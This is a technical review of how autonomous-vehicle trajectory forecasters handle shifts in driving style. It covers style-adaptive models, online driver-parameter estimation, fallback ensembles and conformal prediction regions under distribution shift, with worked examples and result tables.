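Shao and colleagues measured speed, acceleration and forecasting error at their six junctions. The results do not support faster driving as the explanation for why forecasters transfer badly, because forecasters from junctions with similar speeds did not transfer similarly well.

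Speeds and accelerations tended to be higher at a junction in Bulgaria and two of the American ones, which Shao and colleagues interpret as more aggressive motion. Forecasters trained on data from GL, one of these two American junctions, were among the best when tested at all six places. Those trained on the Bulgarian data were the worst overall. Shao and colleagues suggest this was because the Bulgarian dataset was too small and its roadside cameras added more noise than drones would have.

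The speed distributions are also hard to interpret as measures of driving style, because they include pedestrians and because only the Tianjin and Bulgarian junctions have traffic signals.

Comparing recordings from one place at different times of day avoids differences between locations. *Exploring Round Dataset for Domain Generalization in Autonomous Vehicle Trajectory Prediction* (2024) examines drone recordings of 13,746 road users in the rounD dataset. Speed and acceleration varied more in the morning than in the afternoon, and speeds were lower around noon. The preprint suggests that morning drivers may be hurrying to work, but has no data on their reasons.

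Fifteen of the recordings share one roundabout layout and seven share another. If the recordings of one roundabout cover several times of day, a researcher could train a forecaster on its morning traffic and test it on its noon traffic, with the same road, camera and labelling method. This would not completely isolate driving style, because traffic density changes too. Comparing only cars with a similar gap ahead and similar surrounding traffic would help, but leave fewer examples.

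### Automated cars in the traffic mix

The mix of driving styles can also change on a single road as automated cars join the traffic. Tesla's driver-assistance software lets the driver choose a speed profile, and journalists have reported that Waymo's robotaxis now drive more assertively. These examples show that traffic is changing, but not how much the change affects forecasting error.

Automated cars may differ less from human drivers than human drivers differ from one another. *From Micro to Macro Flow Modeling* finds differences between automated and human-driven vehicles, but attributes most of the variation in its style measure to differences between individual vehicles of either kind.

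Suppose human drivers keep an average headway of 1.5 seconds and automated cars average 2 seconds, with a standard deviation of half a second in both groups. If one car in ten is automated, the difference between the groups accounts for only about 8 percent of the variation in headway. But a forecaster that predicted every car would settle at the human average would place the typical automated car 7.5 metres too close to the vehicle ahead at 15 metres per second. Averaging over all traffic would mostly hide this error, which would matter most in districts where robotaxis are common.

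People may also adjust their driving to the automated vehicles around them. In the truck simulator experiment, the share of automated trucks accounted for 30 percent of the variance in how much participants looked at trucks, but its effect on driving was much smaller than the differences between participants. *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* also found no detectable difference in how individual drivers adjusted their following distances as the share changed. If the same holds on real roads, a forecaster might need only a small correction for this effect.

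The driving style of an automated fleet can change much faster than human driving habits. A software update could alter the headway of thousands of cars overnight, and recordings from the previous month would no longer show how those cars drive. Selectable speed profiles also make forecasting harder, because two identical cars with the same software can drive differently.

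## Forecasters that recognise or adapt to driving style

When a software update changes how a fleet drives, or a forecaster is deployed in a city with more aggressive drivers, collecting new recordings and retraining take time. Researchers have therefore built forecasters that estimate style from the motion they observe, or that adjust after a few new examples. Some researchers test these forecasters only on a random split, where the training and test drivers come from the same population. A lower error on that split shows that information about style helps with drivers from that population, but not whether it helps when the population changes.

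### Style as an input

One approach adds a description of style to the forecaster's usual inputs, as Zheng and colleagues did with their embeddings. Wen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Driving-Style-Adaptive Framework for Vehicle Trajectory Prediction*, describe style with basis functions, simple curves that add up to a path. Each style has its own set. The framework combines these sets for each vehicle and adjusts their degree, which determines how complicated the path can be.

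If the curves are powers of time, a car at constant speed needs only the first power, a car that brakes evenly also needs the second, and a car that accelerates hard and then brakes needs at least the third. The combination of curves also partly explains the forecast, because an engineer can see which style's curves contributed most to it.

Wen and colleagues report that the framework outperforms earlier forecasters on public recordings of real traffic, but in their abstract they mention no test on a style missing from the training data. Such a test would matter because the curves come from styles in that data. Suppose the gentlest drivers in the training data accelerate at 1 metre per second squared and the hardest at 2. If the framework takes a weighted average of the two, it can't produce an acceleration of 3, and its forecast for a driver who accelerates that hard will be at least 4.5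 metres short after three seconds.

Other recent forecasters use a small number of fixed styles. *Interaction-aware and driving style-aware trajectory prediction for heterogeneous vehicles in mixed traffic* (Zhang, Xing and Wang, 2025) derives three car-following styles from highD. *Personalized trajectory inference framework integrating driving behavior recognition and temporal dependency learning* (Yang, Cao and Fang, 2025) gives each of three styles a separate sub-network. Both methods must still assign a driver to one of their three styles, even if the driver is more extreme than all of them.

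Liao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *BAT*, avoid fixed categories. Their forecaster represents traffic as a graph in which each vehicle is a point, with a line to every other vehicle within a set distance. It then computes three measures of how central each vehicle is:

- degree, a running total over time of the number of vehicles within range
- closeness, which for n neighbours is (n − 1) divided by the sum of their distances
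- eigenvector centrality, which gives more weight to neighbours that are themselves well connected

BAT uses the rate at which these measures change to estimate how likely a distinctive behaviour is. It uses how quickly that rate itself changes to estimate how strongly the behaviour affects other traffic. A recurrent network turns both estimates into a behaviour vector for the decoder. Nobody has to label drivers as aggressive or cautious, or decide when a manoeuvre begins and ends. BAT's successor, *Minds on the Move* (2025), uses similar indices and adds one based on jerk.

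These measures are only loosely related to style. Because degree is a running total, its rate of change is the number of vehicles nearby, which reflects traffic density more than the driver. Closeness can rise equally for a fast driver and a slow one. If a fast car gains at 5 metres per second on two slower cars 20 and 30 metres ahead, its closeness rises from 1/50 to 1/40 in one second. The closeness of a slow car rises by the same amount if two faster cars 20 and 30 metres behind gain on it at the same rate. The behaviour measures alone don't distinguish these two drivers, but BAT also receives the vehicles' positions, so it may still learn to tell them apart.

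Liao and colleagues tested BAT on NGSIM, highD, rounD and MoCAD, a new dataset that an automated bus recorded in Macao. They split each dataset by ordinary sampling, so the test drivers were like the training drivers. They also emphasise that BAT beat most other forecasters after training on a quarter of the data. That is useful for anyone with few recordings, but a random quarter of the data contains roughly the same mix of drivers as the whole, so the result does not show how BAT handles a different mix.

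### Separating style from other causes

Liu, Cadei and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robust and Adaptive Motion Forecasting*, designed their forecaster for distribution shift from the start. They divide the influences on motion into three groups:

- invariant variables, such as inertia and the tendency to move towards a goal, which work the same way everywhere
- style confounders, such as the distance people keep from one another, which affect motion but vary between places
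- spurious features, such as noise in the recordings, which correlate with future motion without causing it

A forecaster should keep the first group, adjust to the second and ignore the third. Ordinary training makes no such distinction, because it rewards any correlation that lowers the average error. Liu and colleagues therefore keep recordings from different places separate and minimise

average over places of [Rₑ + λ · ‖∇Rₑ‖²],

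where Rₑ is the forecasting error in place e, ∇Rₑ is its gradient with respect to the decoder's weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the same decoder is optimal everywhere, every gradient is zero and the penalty disappears.

In the yellow-light example, a forecaster trained on equal amounts of data from both towns, but unable to tell them apart, gives accelerating a probability of 0.4. A lower probability would reduce squared error in the first town, and a higher one would reduce it in the second. The gradients are +0.4 and −0.4, so they average to zero and ordinary training stops there. The penalty squares each town's gradient separately, giving 0.4² = 0.16 in each, which is above zero because 0.4 is not the best probability for either town.

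In this example, however, the towns differ in style, and no single probability is right for both. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty tends to make a forecaster discard style along with the spurious features. They add a second encoder to put style back:

1. Train the main encoder and the decoder with the penalty.
2. Train a style encoder on longer recordings in which the style is visible. A contrastive loss moves the descriptions of two scenes from the same place closer together and those from different places further apart.
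3. Train a small network, the style modulator, to combine the two descriptions, while the main encoder stays fixed.
4. In a new place, retrain only a small part of the forecaster, such as the style modulator.

The forecaster can also refine a prediction while in use. It passes the predicted path through the style encoder, compares the result with reference scenes from the new place, and adjusts its internal activations to bring the two closer, leaving its weights unchanged. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, the correct reference scene moved the forecast towards the true path, but a reference scene from a different style moved it towards that style. Reference scenes from cautious drivers could therefore worsen the forecast for an aggressive driver.

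Liu and colleagues first tested the forecasters on pedestrians in the ETH-UCY recordings. They added an artificial noise level as an input and linked it to the curvature of the path much more strongly in the test data than in training. When the link was eight times as strong as the strongest in training, the ordinary forecaster's average error was about three times as large as on familiar data, while the error of the forecasters with the penalty changed much less. The same problem could arise with vehicles, since recording noise differs between datasets.

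To test style, Liu and colleagues simulated agents that cross a circle while keeping a minimum distance from one another. They trained with minimum distances of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 metres and tested with other distances. The table gives average errors for an ordinary forecaster and for the version with both the penalty and the style module.

| Minimum distance | Ordinary | Penalty and style module | Reduction |
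|---|---|---|---|
| Training distances | 0.113 | 0.065 | 42% |
| 0.4 m | 0.112 | 0.069 | 38% |
| 0.6 m | 0.192 | 0.107 | 44% |
| 0.7 m | 0.246 | 0.156 | 37% |
| 0.8 m | 0.309 | 0.221 | 28% |

These tests do involve shift, and the style module has lower error than the ordinary forecaster in all of them. But its advantage is almost as large at familiar distances, and shrinks in percentage terms as the style moves further from the training range. Between the training distances and 0.8 metres, its error grows by a factor of 3.4, compared with 2.7 for the ordinary forecaster. The style encoder also receives example scenes that the ordinary forecaster does not, so some of the gain may come from the extra information.

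Retraining only the style modulator on 128 new examples was about as accurate as retraining the whole forecaster on 320. Liu and colleagues found a similar advantage on the Stanford Drone Dataset. They divided it by type of road user and average speed, trained on three groups and adapted to the fourth. This division resembles the speed splits described earlier, but none of these tests isolates car drivers. The method also assigns a style to a place, although a city street contains drivers of many styles at once.

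### Small adapters for a new style

Kothari, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Motion Style Transfer*, start from an ordinary trained forecaster and freeze its weights. They then add a motion style adapter (MoSA) beside selected layers of the encoder. If a layer normally multiplies its input h by a weight matrix W, the adapted layer computes

output = W · h + B · A · h.

A reduces the input to a few numbers, and B expands them back to the original size. Only A and B change during adaptation. For a layer with 512 inputs and outputs, W has 262,144 weights. If A reduces the input to four numbers, A and B have 4,096 weights between them, or 1.6 percent as many. The weights in A and B start close to zero, so the forecaster initially behaves as it did before adaptation.

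The design assumes that a new style changes only a few aspects of motion, perhaps preferred speed and following distance, while inertia and the need to avoid collisions stay the same. The small number of adjustable weights also makes it harder for the forecaster to memorise a handful of examples.

Some forecasters have separate encoders for the map and past motion. In these models, Kothari and colleagues can add adapters only where they expect a change, such as in the motion encoder when the road users differ but the roads are the same. This requires knowing what kind of shift has occurred.

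Their main test moves a forecaster from pedestrians to cyclists in the Stanford Drone Dataset. Without adaptation, its final error on cyclists was 58 pixels for the closest of 20 predictions. The table shows the error after adaptation.

| Cyclist examples | 10 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain the whole forecaster | 57.3 | 52.6 | 46.3 |
| Retrain the encoder | 51.9 | 46.8 | 43.1 |
| Adapters only | 50.0 | 45.6 | 41.7 |

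With thirty examples, adapters reduced the error by 28 percent, and retraining the encoder achieved most of that reduction. Results were similar in a second test on new scenes from drone recordings of junctions, where the error fell from 33 pixels to 20.4 with adapters and to 21.1 with a retrained encoder.

The adapted forecaster placed cyclists' destinations farther away and on the road instead of the pavement. It had therefore learned, in part, to predict higher speeds, which is encouraging for adapting forecasters to driving style. But cyclists also use different parts of the street from pedestrians, whereas aggressive and cautious drivers share the same lanes and may differ only in timing.

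The test most relevant to autonomous vehicles uses the Level 5 dataset. Kothari and colleagues trained a forecaster on one part of a city and adapted it to another, where the adapters did 20 percent better than standard retraining. This also tests distribution shift, but the roads changed along with any difference in driving, and the gain is over another adaptation method.

For drivers, the approach seems best suited to an operator entering a new city, who could collect a few dozen typical paths and adapt the forecaster before using it widely. It is less suitable for adapting to a single unfamiliar car, which provides only one unfinished path and may be gone before the adapters can be trained on it.

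### Estimating a driver's parameters online

A forecaster can instead fit a driver model to each car while observing it. *Online Parameter Estimation for Human Driver Behavior Prediction* (Bhattacharyya, Senanayake and colleagues, 2020) does this using IDM with random variation added to the acceleration. It estimates two parameters per driver, the desired speed and the amount of random variation, and uses fixed values for the rest.

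After each new position xₜ, Bayes' rule updates the probability of every possible set of parameters θ:

p(θ | x₁ … xₜ) ∝ p(xₜ | θ) · p(θ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁).

Parameters that predicted the latest position well become more probable. The exact calculation is difficult, so Bhattacharyya and colleagues use a particle filter, which replaces the full distribution with a collection of candidate drivers, or particles:

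1. Spread the candidates evenly over a grid, with desired speeds half a metre per second apart.
2. Use each candidate's parameters to predict the car's next position.
3. Give each candidate a weight according to how close its prediction was to the true position.
4. Draw a new collection in proportion to these weights, so that good candidates multiply and bad ones disappear.
5. Shift the best fifth of the candidates slightly at random, which stops the collection from settling too early on one answer.
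6. Repeat for the next position, then simulate the car forward with the surviving parameters.

They tested the filter on 15 scenes from NGSIM and 15 from highD, with 20 cars in each. The table gives the position error after five seconds, in metres.

| | NGSIM | highD |
|---|---|---|
| Particle filter | 5.90 | 8.02 |
| Constant speed | 6.24 | 2.42 |
| IDM, one set of parameters fitted in advance | 7.34 | 35.13 |
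| IDM, default parameters | 27.78 | 18.30 |
| Neural network trained to imitate drivers | 10.42 | 13.63 |

The third row clearly shows a change in drivers. The fitted desired speed is 17.8 metres per second (64 km/h), which suits congested American traffic. A driver with those parameters travelling at 30 metres per second on an empty German motorway would brake at about 5.3 metres per second squared. The filter avoids most of this error because it estimates a higher desired speed for the German drivers.

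However, assuming constant speed was more than three times as accurate as the filter on highD, and almost as accurate on NGSIM. Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest that the fixed values for headway and minimum gap may be the cause. Those values are assumptions about the population, so a filter that estimates only desired speed can still lose accuracy when following distances change.

The paper also does not make clear whether the five seconds the model predicts come after the seconds used to estimate its parameters. If they are the same seconds, the table shows how well the model can reproduce a driver's observed motion, which is easier than predicting future motion. The filter was slow too, taking 30 seconds to process five seconds of traffic with 20 cars.

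### How much a few seconds reveal

The main objection to all these methods is that a few seconds of calm driving may contain almost no information about style. The particle filter's calculation can quantify this. Suppose a car follows another at a steady speed, and its driver's desired speed is equally likely to be 25 or 35 metres per second. The other parameters are the same in both cases, including a maximum acceleration of 1.5 metres per second squared. The observed gap between the cars is the one at which the driver with the higher desired speed would settle.

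At 20 metres per second, a driver with the lower desired speed would be slowing by 0.45 metres per second squared at that gap. At 10 metres per second the difference is only 0.03. If random variation in acceleration has a standard deviation of 0.5 and each second counts as one independent observation, a car that simply holds its speed gives these probabilities for the higher desired speed:

| Seconds observed | 1 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
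|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following at 20 m/s | 60% | 78% | 89% | 96% |
| Following at 10 m/s | 50.0% | 50.1% | 50.2% | 50.3% |

In the slower traffic, reaching 95 percent would take about half an hour. Observing drivers for longer is a poor remedy when the situation leads them to drive alike.

Following distance can be much more informative. *Driving Style Recognition at First Impression for Online Trajectory Prediction* tested this on 833 pairs of cars from fifteen minutes of traffic on the I-80 freeway. It used 666 pairs to define three driving styles and fit Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) parameters to each, then tried two ways of recognising style in the other 167.

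The first method computed 13 features of the car's motion, such as mean speed and smallest gap, and chose the nearest style. It needed at least two seconds of observation to outperform a single set of parameters for all drivers, and even then it reduced the five-second error only from 1.88 to 1.83 metres. The second method chose the style whose parameters best explained the car's acceleration, given its speed and gap. It outperformed the single set after a tenth of a second of observation, and at best reduced the error to 1.42 metres.

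A tenth of a second of observation can be enough to infer driving style because the gap to the car ahead results from the driver's earlier choices. Suppose a car holds a steady 10 metres per second, 12 metres behind another at the same speed. IDM predicts braking at about 1.2 metres per second squared with the study's timid parameters, and very slight acceleration with the aggressive ones. A single observation of the driver holding a steady speed at that gap is therefore strong evidence against the timid style.

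This answers the objection well for cars that are following others. However, the test used a random split of drivers from the same fifteen minutes on the same road, so it did not measure performance under shift. Only 48 of the 666 drivers used to define the styles were timid, which makes the parameters for that style less certain. The method also has little information to use when a car is alone on the road or first in line at a traffic light.

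Another approach is to observe a driver for longer than a benchmark allows. An autonomous vehicle may follow the same car for minutes and can keep updating its estimate of the driver's style, although most other cars soon leave its view. The system must also decide when to discard old evidence. The particle filter assumes that style stays fixed, and the I-80 study leaves the choice of time window to future work. Kujanpää and colleagues found consistent driver settings only on their longest paths, which gives some support for longer observation.

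A forecaster that can't identify individual drivers can still learn about the local population. The forecaster from the first town predicts that 20 percent of cars will accelerate at the yellow light. Suppose this prior estimate has the weight of 20 observations, and 30 of 50 cars accelerate at the light in the second town. The new estimate is (4 + 30) / (20 + 50), or 49 percent. The expected Brier penalty falls from 0.40 to 0.25, close to the 0.24 for a forecaster trained there.

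This correction needs no information about individual drivers, and vehicles in a fleet could pool their observations. But it works only for situations that recur often enough to be counted, and it takes time to detect another change. It would also do little for the first vehicle to arrive in the second town.

### Correcting for road shape

Changing how a forecaster represents motion can make unfamiliar scenes look more like familiar ones. *Improving the Generalizability of Trajectory Prediction Models with Frenét-Based Domain Normalization* (Ye, Zhou and Wang, 2023) replaces ordinary map coordinates with Frenet coordinates, which give a car's distance along a lane and its sideways distance from the lane's centre. A car following a bend then has almost the same coordinates as one on a straight road.

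The method first has to choose a lane, which is difficult at a junction. It picks the lane whose centreline best matches the car's recent path in distance and shape. It converts the positions before they enter the forecaster, so it works with many existing models.

The table gives minFDE in metres for three of the five forecasters that Ye and colleagues tested on the Argoverse split described earlier, which holds out three groups of scenes.

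| | Familiar, ordinary | Familiar, Frenet | Withheld, ordinary | Withheld, Frenet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour with map | 1.389 | 1.719 | 3.750 | 2.022 |
| HiVT | 1.208 | 1.237 | 1.384 | 1.260 |
| LaneGCN | 1.097 | 1.104 | 1.155 | 1.122 |

The correction reduced HiVT's error on the withheld scenes by 9 percent and raised its error on familiar scenes by 2 percent. Both versions were tested on the same withheld scenes, so the gain is evidence of robustness to that shift, but the shift was mainly in road shape rather than driving.

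Frenet coordinates don't remove differences in speed the way they remove differences in road shape. After three seconds, a car at 10 metres per second is 30 metres further along its lane and one at 20 metres per second is 60 metres further, however the road bends. On a straight road, Frenet coordinates carry the same information as the original ones. They could still help indirectly if a forecaster that no longer has to learn road shapes makes better use of its examples of fast driving.

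Dividing distances by the car's present speed would be a more direct correction. At constant speed, both cars would then travel three units in three seconds. But if both accelerated at 2 metres per second squared, each would travel 9 metres further in that time, which is 0.9 units for the slower car and 0.45 for the faster one. Scaling would make the motion of steady cars at different speeds more similar, but it would add a difference between cars that accelerate equally hard.

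### Switching to a simpler forecaster

Switching to a simpler rule when a learned forecaster is unreliable may also improve predictions. In *Adaptive Prediction Ensemble*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) combine the learned forecaster MTR with a rule that assumes the car keeps its present velocity, and train a router network to choose between them. They found that the rule beat MTR in a considerable number of scenes from an unfamiliar dataset, even though learned forecasters are much better on average on familiar data.

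The router learns from pairs of predictions for the same vehicle. One comes from MTR and the other from the rule, and the true path shows which was closer. The router gives each a score R, and training minimises

loss = −log σ(R(better) − R(worse)),

where σ is usually the logistic function, which turns a difference in scores into a probability. If the better prediction scores one point more, the loss is 0.31. If it scores one point less, the loss is 1.31. Li and colleagues describe σ as a ReLU, but that would make the loss infinite whenever the router ranked a pair wrongly, so this is probably an error in the description.

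The router trains alongside MTR, using its predictions from the first round onwards. Many of these are worse than the simple rule's predictions early in training, but few are by the end. This gives the router many examples from which to learn to recognise bad predictions, which a fully trained MTR would rarely produce on its own training data. Li and colleagues argue that ranking two finished predictions is also easier than making one, so the router should handle unfamiliar scenes better than MTR does.

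Two forecasters were trained on Waymo and tested on Argoverse, and vice versa, with no retraining in between. Combining them worked better than using either alone, particularly at long horizons and when many of the scenes were unfamiliar. Testing across datasets is a stronger test than a random split, but the two datasets differ in much besides their drivers, so the gain may have little to do with driving style.

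For aggressive drivers, the benefit would depend on how they drive. Constant velocity is a sensible fallback for a car that is unusually fast but steady, and it was by far the best predictor on highD in the particle filter experiment. It is a poor fallback for a driver who accelerates unusually hard. Li and colleagues chose the rule for its simplicity and note that a more complicated one could replace it. An IDM forecast with parameters estimated online would be a natural candidate.

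A system can also add learned forecasters over time. *Architecture of Dynamically Expandable Interactive Trajectory Predictor* outlines a system that trains a new expert for each new task and compares it with the earlier ones before deciding whether to expand. If the tasks are unlabelled, an additional network for each task measures how familiar the input is. An operator could treat each city or automated fleet as a task if its traffic looks different enough for the system to choose the right expert.

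At the yellow light, a router that uses only the scene and the predictions would make the same choice in both towns, because neither input distinguishes the towns. It would need another signal, such as the location or a record of recent errors like the one Guo and Su monitor.

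## Coverage guarantees when the drivers change

A poor forecast of an aggressive driver does less harm if the planner leaves enough room for the error. Conformal prediction is a statistical method for calculating how much room to leave. It uses a forecaster's past errors to draw a region around each new forecast, and it guarantees how often the true path will fall inside. The guarantee holds for any forecaster, however inaccurate, but only while drivers behave as they did when those errors were measured.

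### A region with a guarantee

Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, describe the usual version, split conformal prediction. For a vehicle's position in five seconds, it works as follows:

1. Train the forecaster on one part of the recordings and keep K other cases for calibration.
2. For each calibration case, compute a score, such as the distance between the predicted and the true position.
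3. Choose an acceptable miss rate δ, sort the scores, and take the one at rank (K + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up.
4. Draw a circle with that radius around every new forecast.

With 99 calibration cases and a miss rate of 10 percent, the radius is the 90th smallest error. The guarantee assumes that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90 percent chance of being among the 90 smallest.

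To cover a whole path, *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) divides the error at each time step by a constant for that step and uses the largest result as the score. This lets the prediction circles grow with the forecast horizon.

In *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026), calibration on held-out data brought coverage close to the 95 percent target on familiar traffic.

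### A new mix of drivers

The guarantee is an average over all cases, so coverage can differ between kinds of driver. Suppose the region covers 95 percent of cautious drivers and 70 percent of aggressive ones. If 20 percent of drivers are aggressive, coverage is 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 70 = 90 percent, as intended. If the aggressive share rises to 60 percent, coverage falls to 0.4 × 95 + 0.6 × 70 = 80 percent, and the miss rate doubles from 10 to 20 percent.

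How much wider the region must be depends on how the errors are distributed. If the errors follow exponential distributions, with means of 1 metre for cautious drivers and 2.49 metres for aggressive ones, a radius of 3.0 metres gives the coverage above. Restoring 90 percent coverage in the new traffic requires a radius of 4.6 metres, an increase of 52 percent that makes the circle's area 2.3 times as large. Even then, the region covers 99 percent of cautious drivers but only 84 percent of aggressive ones.

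Recalibrating on the new drivers would find this radius, but it requires recordings of them. Three other repairs need less data or different data.

### Reweighting the calibration data

Weighted conformal prediction gives each calibration case a weight,

w(x) = density of input x in the new traffic / density of x in the calibration data,

and takes a weighted quantile of the scores. If the inputs reveal each driver's style, cautious cases get a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 and aggressive ones 0.6/0.2 = 3. The result is the correct radius of 4.6 metres.

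The method needs inputs from the new traffic to estimate the ratio, but no outcomes. It assumes pure covariate shift, and that assumption fails when driving style is hidden. Suppose the only visible sign of style is recent speeding, seen in 10 percent of cautious drivers and 30 percent of aggressive ones. Speeding cases then get a weight of 1.57 and the others 0.91. After weighting, aggressive drivers make up 22 percent of the data, but they make up 60 percent of the new traffic. The radius grows only to 3.1 metres, and coverage rises from 80 to 81 percent.

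At the yellow light, where the inputs are identical in both towns, every weight would be 1 and the region wouldn't change at all.

### Allowing for the worst case

Robust conformal prediction needs no inputs from the new traffic, but its user must choose in advance a limit, ε, on how much the distribution of forecast errors there could differ from the one in the calibration data. An f-divergence, such as KL divergence, measures the difference. The method guarantees coverage for every error distribution within that limit.

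For KL divergence and a target of 90 percent, the radius must cover a share β of the calibration cases, where

0.9 · ln(0.9 / β) + 0.1 · ln(0.1 / (1 − β)) = ε.

In the example, the KL divergence between the two error distributions is about 0.06 nats. The equation gives β = 97.3 percent and a radius of 5.4 metres. This radius is larger than this shift requires because the region also has to cover worse shifts of the same size.

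An engineer would rarely know that divergence. If they know only that the aggressive share might rise from 20 to 60 percent, they can safely bound it by the divergence between the two driver mixes, which is 0.38 nats. β is then 99.9 percent and the radius is 13.6 metres.

*Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025) gives a simpler rule, which adds the total variation distance to the target coverage. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. Here it is 0.13, so the radius would have to cover 103 percent of the calibration cases, which no finite radius can do. Lindemann and colleagues warn that large shifts can make robust regions infinite, but in this example a radius of 4.6 metres would have been enough.

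| Method | Information about the new traffic | Radius | Coverage there |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | None | 3.0 m | 80% |
| Reweighting by recent speeding | Share of speeding cars | 3.1 m | 81% |
| Reweighting by style | Share of each style, and each calibration driver's style | 4.6 m | 90% |
| Robust, ε = 0.06 | Limit on the change in errors | 5.4 m | 93% |
| Robust, ε = 0.38 | Limit on the change in the driver mix | 13.6 m | 99.7% |
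| Robust, total variation 0.13 | Limit on the change in errors | infinite | 100% |

These figures assume a large calibration set. *Adapting Prediction Sets to Distribution Shifts Without Labels* (2024) notes that methods that use no outcomes from deployment assume an "easy" shift, in which the calibration data still allow some inference about the new distribution.

### Adjusting after each miss

Adaptive conformal inference uses the outcomes themselves. After each forecast it changes the miss rate that sets the radius:

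δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + γ(δ − eₜ),

where eₜ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. With a target of 10 percent and a step size of 0.01, each miss lowers δₜ by 0.009, which widens the region, and each hit raises it by 0.001. In the new traffic, δₜ has to fall from 10 to about 4 percent of the old errors. It initially falls by an average of 0.001 per forecast, so the correction takes at least 60 forecasts, and more in practice because it slows as coverage improves.

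This method makes no assumption about the kind of shift, so it also works when drivers' styles are hidden. But it has to wait for the true paths, and it guarantees only average coverage over a long period. Huang, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts*, give a bound for a version that adjusts the radius directly. Over any W consecutive forecasts,

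miss rate ≤ α + (B + η) / (η · W),

where α is the target miss rate, B the largest possible score and η the step size. If η is a tenth of B, the last term is 11/W. The bound then allows 21 misses in 100 forecasts at a target of 10 percent, and about 111 in 1,000.

A region can also have high average coverage while missing the cases that matter most. If nine drivers in ten are easy to predict and the tenth is aggressive, a region that covers only the easy ones achieves 90 percent coverage. Rahaman and colleagues prefer robust regions because a long-run average does not ensure safety at each moment.

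### CUQDS

*CUQDS* (Huang, He and Miao, 2025) combines an adaptive rule with an estimate of how uncertain each forecast is. The estimate comes from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a larger spread σ to inputs unlike those in training. To save computation, the process compares each input with a small set of summary paths instead of the full training set. An extra term in the training loss links the Gaussian process to the forecaster, so training improves both.

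The interval around a forecast is the predicted position plus or minus q · σ. The multiplier q is first set from validation data. After every test forecast, it rises if the average miss rate so far is above 10 percent and falls if it is below.

The CUQDS paper tests its method on Argoverse 1, with 166,470 sequences for training and 39,472 each for validation and testing. The table shows how often the true path fell within intervals meant to contain it 90 percent of the time. SPCI is an earlier method that trains a model to predict the multiplier.

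| Forecaster | Gaussian process only | SPCI | CUQDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiVT | 60.3% | 70.5% | 83.2% |
| LaneGCN | 49.7% | 60.3% | 74.6% |
| LBA | 57.0% | 60.2% | 72.1% |
| LBF | 56.9% | 61.4% | 71.6% |

CUQDS has the best coverage for every forecaster but never reaches 90 percent. With LaneGCN, fixed split conformal prediction covers only 40.2 percent. Huang, He and Miao take this as evidence that their rule adapts to distribution shift.

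Distribution shift is a doubtful explanation for the fall in coverage to 40 percent, because the paper assumes a shift between the validation and test data without creating or measuring one. Without a shift, split conformal prediction should give at least 90 percent coverage on average. A fall to 40 percent would need a very large shift, yet LaneGCN's minimum final displacement error (minFDE) over six predicted paths was an ordinary 1.09 metres on the test data. The fall seems at least as likely to come from a calibration error or from a Gaussian process that fits the validation data too closely.

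CUQDS's own coverage shortfall is also surprising. With a step size of a tenth of B, the bound above would limit the miss rate to 10.03 percent over 39,472 forecasts. CUQDS uses a different update and its paper gives no step size, so a very small step may explain the shortfall.

CUQDS also improved the forecasts by an average of 7 percent across the accuracy measures, but this doesn't show how the intervals would perform with more aggressive drivers.

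### Tests that change the behaviour of others

Rahaman and colleagues simulated a shift in behaviour in a two-lane corridor that a car shares with two other moving agents. They calibrated with the other agents' speeds between 0.5 and 1.0, then tested with speeds between 0.55 and 1.05 and with destinations in ten different sideways ranges.

One method briefly measures the average sideways speed of other agents, then uses a generative model to produce artificial forecast errors for that kind of traffic. It adds a robust margin to allow for mistakes in the generative model. To account for driving style, it could instead measure average headway or speed relative to the limit.

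When the car planned only once, fixed calibration led to frequent safety violations, and artificial errors without the margin led to some. With the margin, coverage stayed at the 90 percent target and safety was nearly perfect in all ten environments. Replanning at every step prevented many of the collisions, even where coverage was poor.

The speed change was small and the same in every test, so the experiment mostly concerns sideways movement. Setting the margin also required some data from the new environment or data from similar ones.

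A change of city may not change the prediction region much. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) calibrated a constant-velocity forecaster on Boston data from nuScenes and tested it on data from Singapore. The 90th-percentile errors in the two cities were almost identical, at 23.9 and 23.7 metres. The study then calibrated on straight driving and tested on turns, where a method that accounts for the shift achieved 90.5 percent coverage. None of these experiments calibrates on cautious drivers and tests on aggressive ones.

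### Drivers who respond to the autonomous vehicle

An autonomous vehicle that uses a prediction region to plan can change the traffic around it. If it keeps farther away from other cars, their drivers may respond differently from the drivers in the calibration data.

Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, tested this with simulated vehicles that cross a circular area while avoiding one another. They compared calibrating once with four rounds of deploying the vehicle, collecting new paths, retraining the forecaster and recalibrating. Only one vehicle used prediction regions in the two-vehicle tests, while all of them did in the three-vehicle tests.

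| | Target miss rate | Actual miss rate | Collisions | Reached goal safely | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles, no regions | | | 43.0% | 57.0% | 6.10 s |
| Two, calibrated once | 15% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 90.5% | 7.64 s |
| Two, repeated | 15% | 4.1% | 1.5% | 97.0% | 6.83 s |
| Three vehicles, no regions | | | 35.2% | 24.5% | 8.72 s |
| Three, calibrated once | 10% | 40.4% | 2.3% | 88.5% | 11.04 s |
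| Three, repeated | 10% | 7.1% | 0.0% | 97.0% | 11.90 s |

A single calibration made the prediction regions much too large with two vehicles and much too small with three. An engineer therefore can't assume that the other vehicles' response will make the original regions safer.

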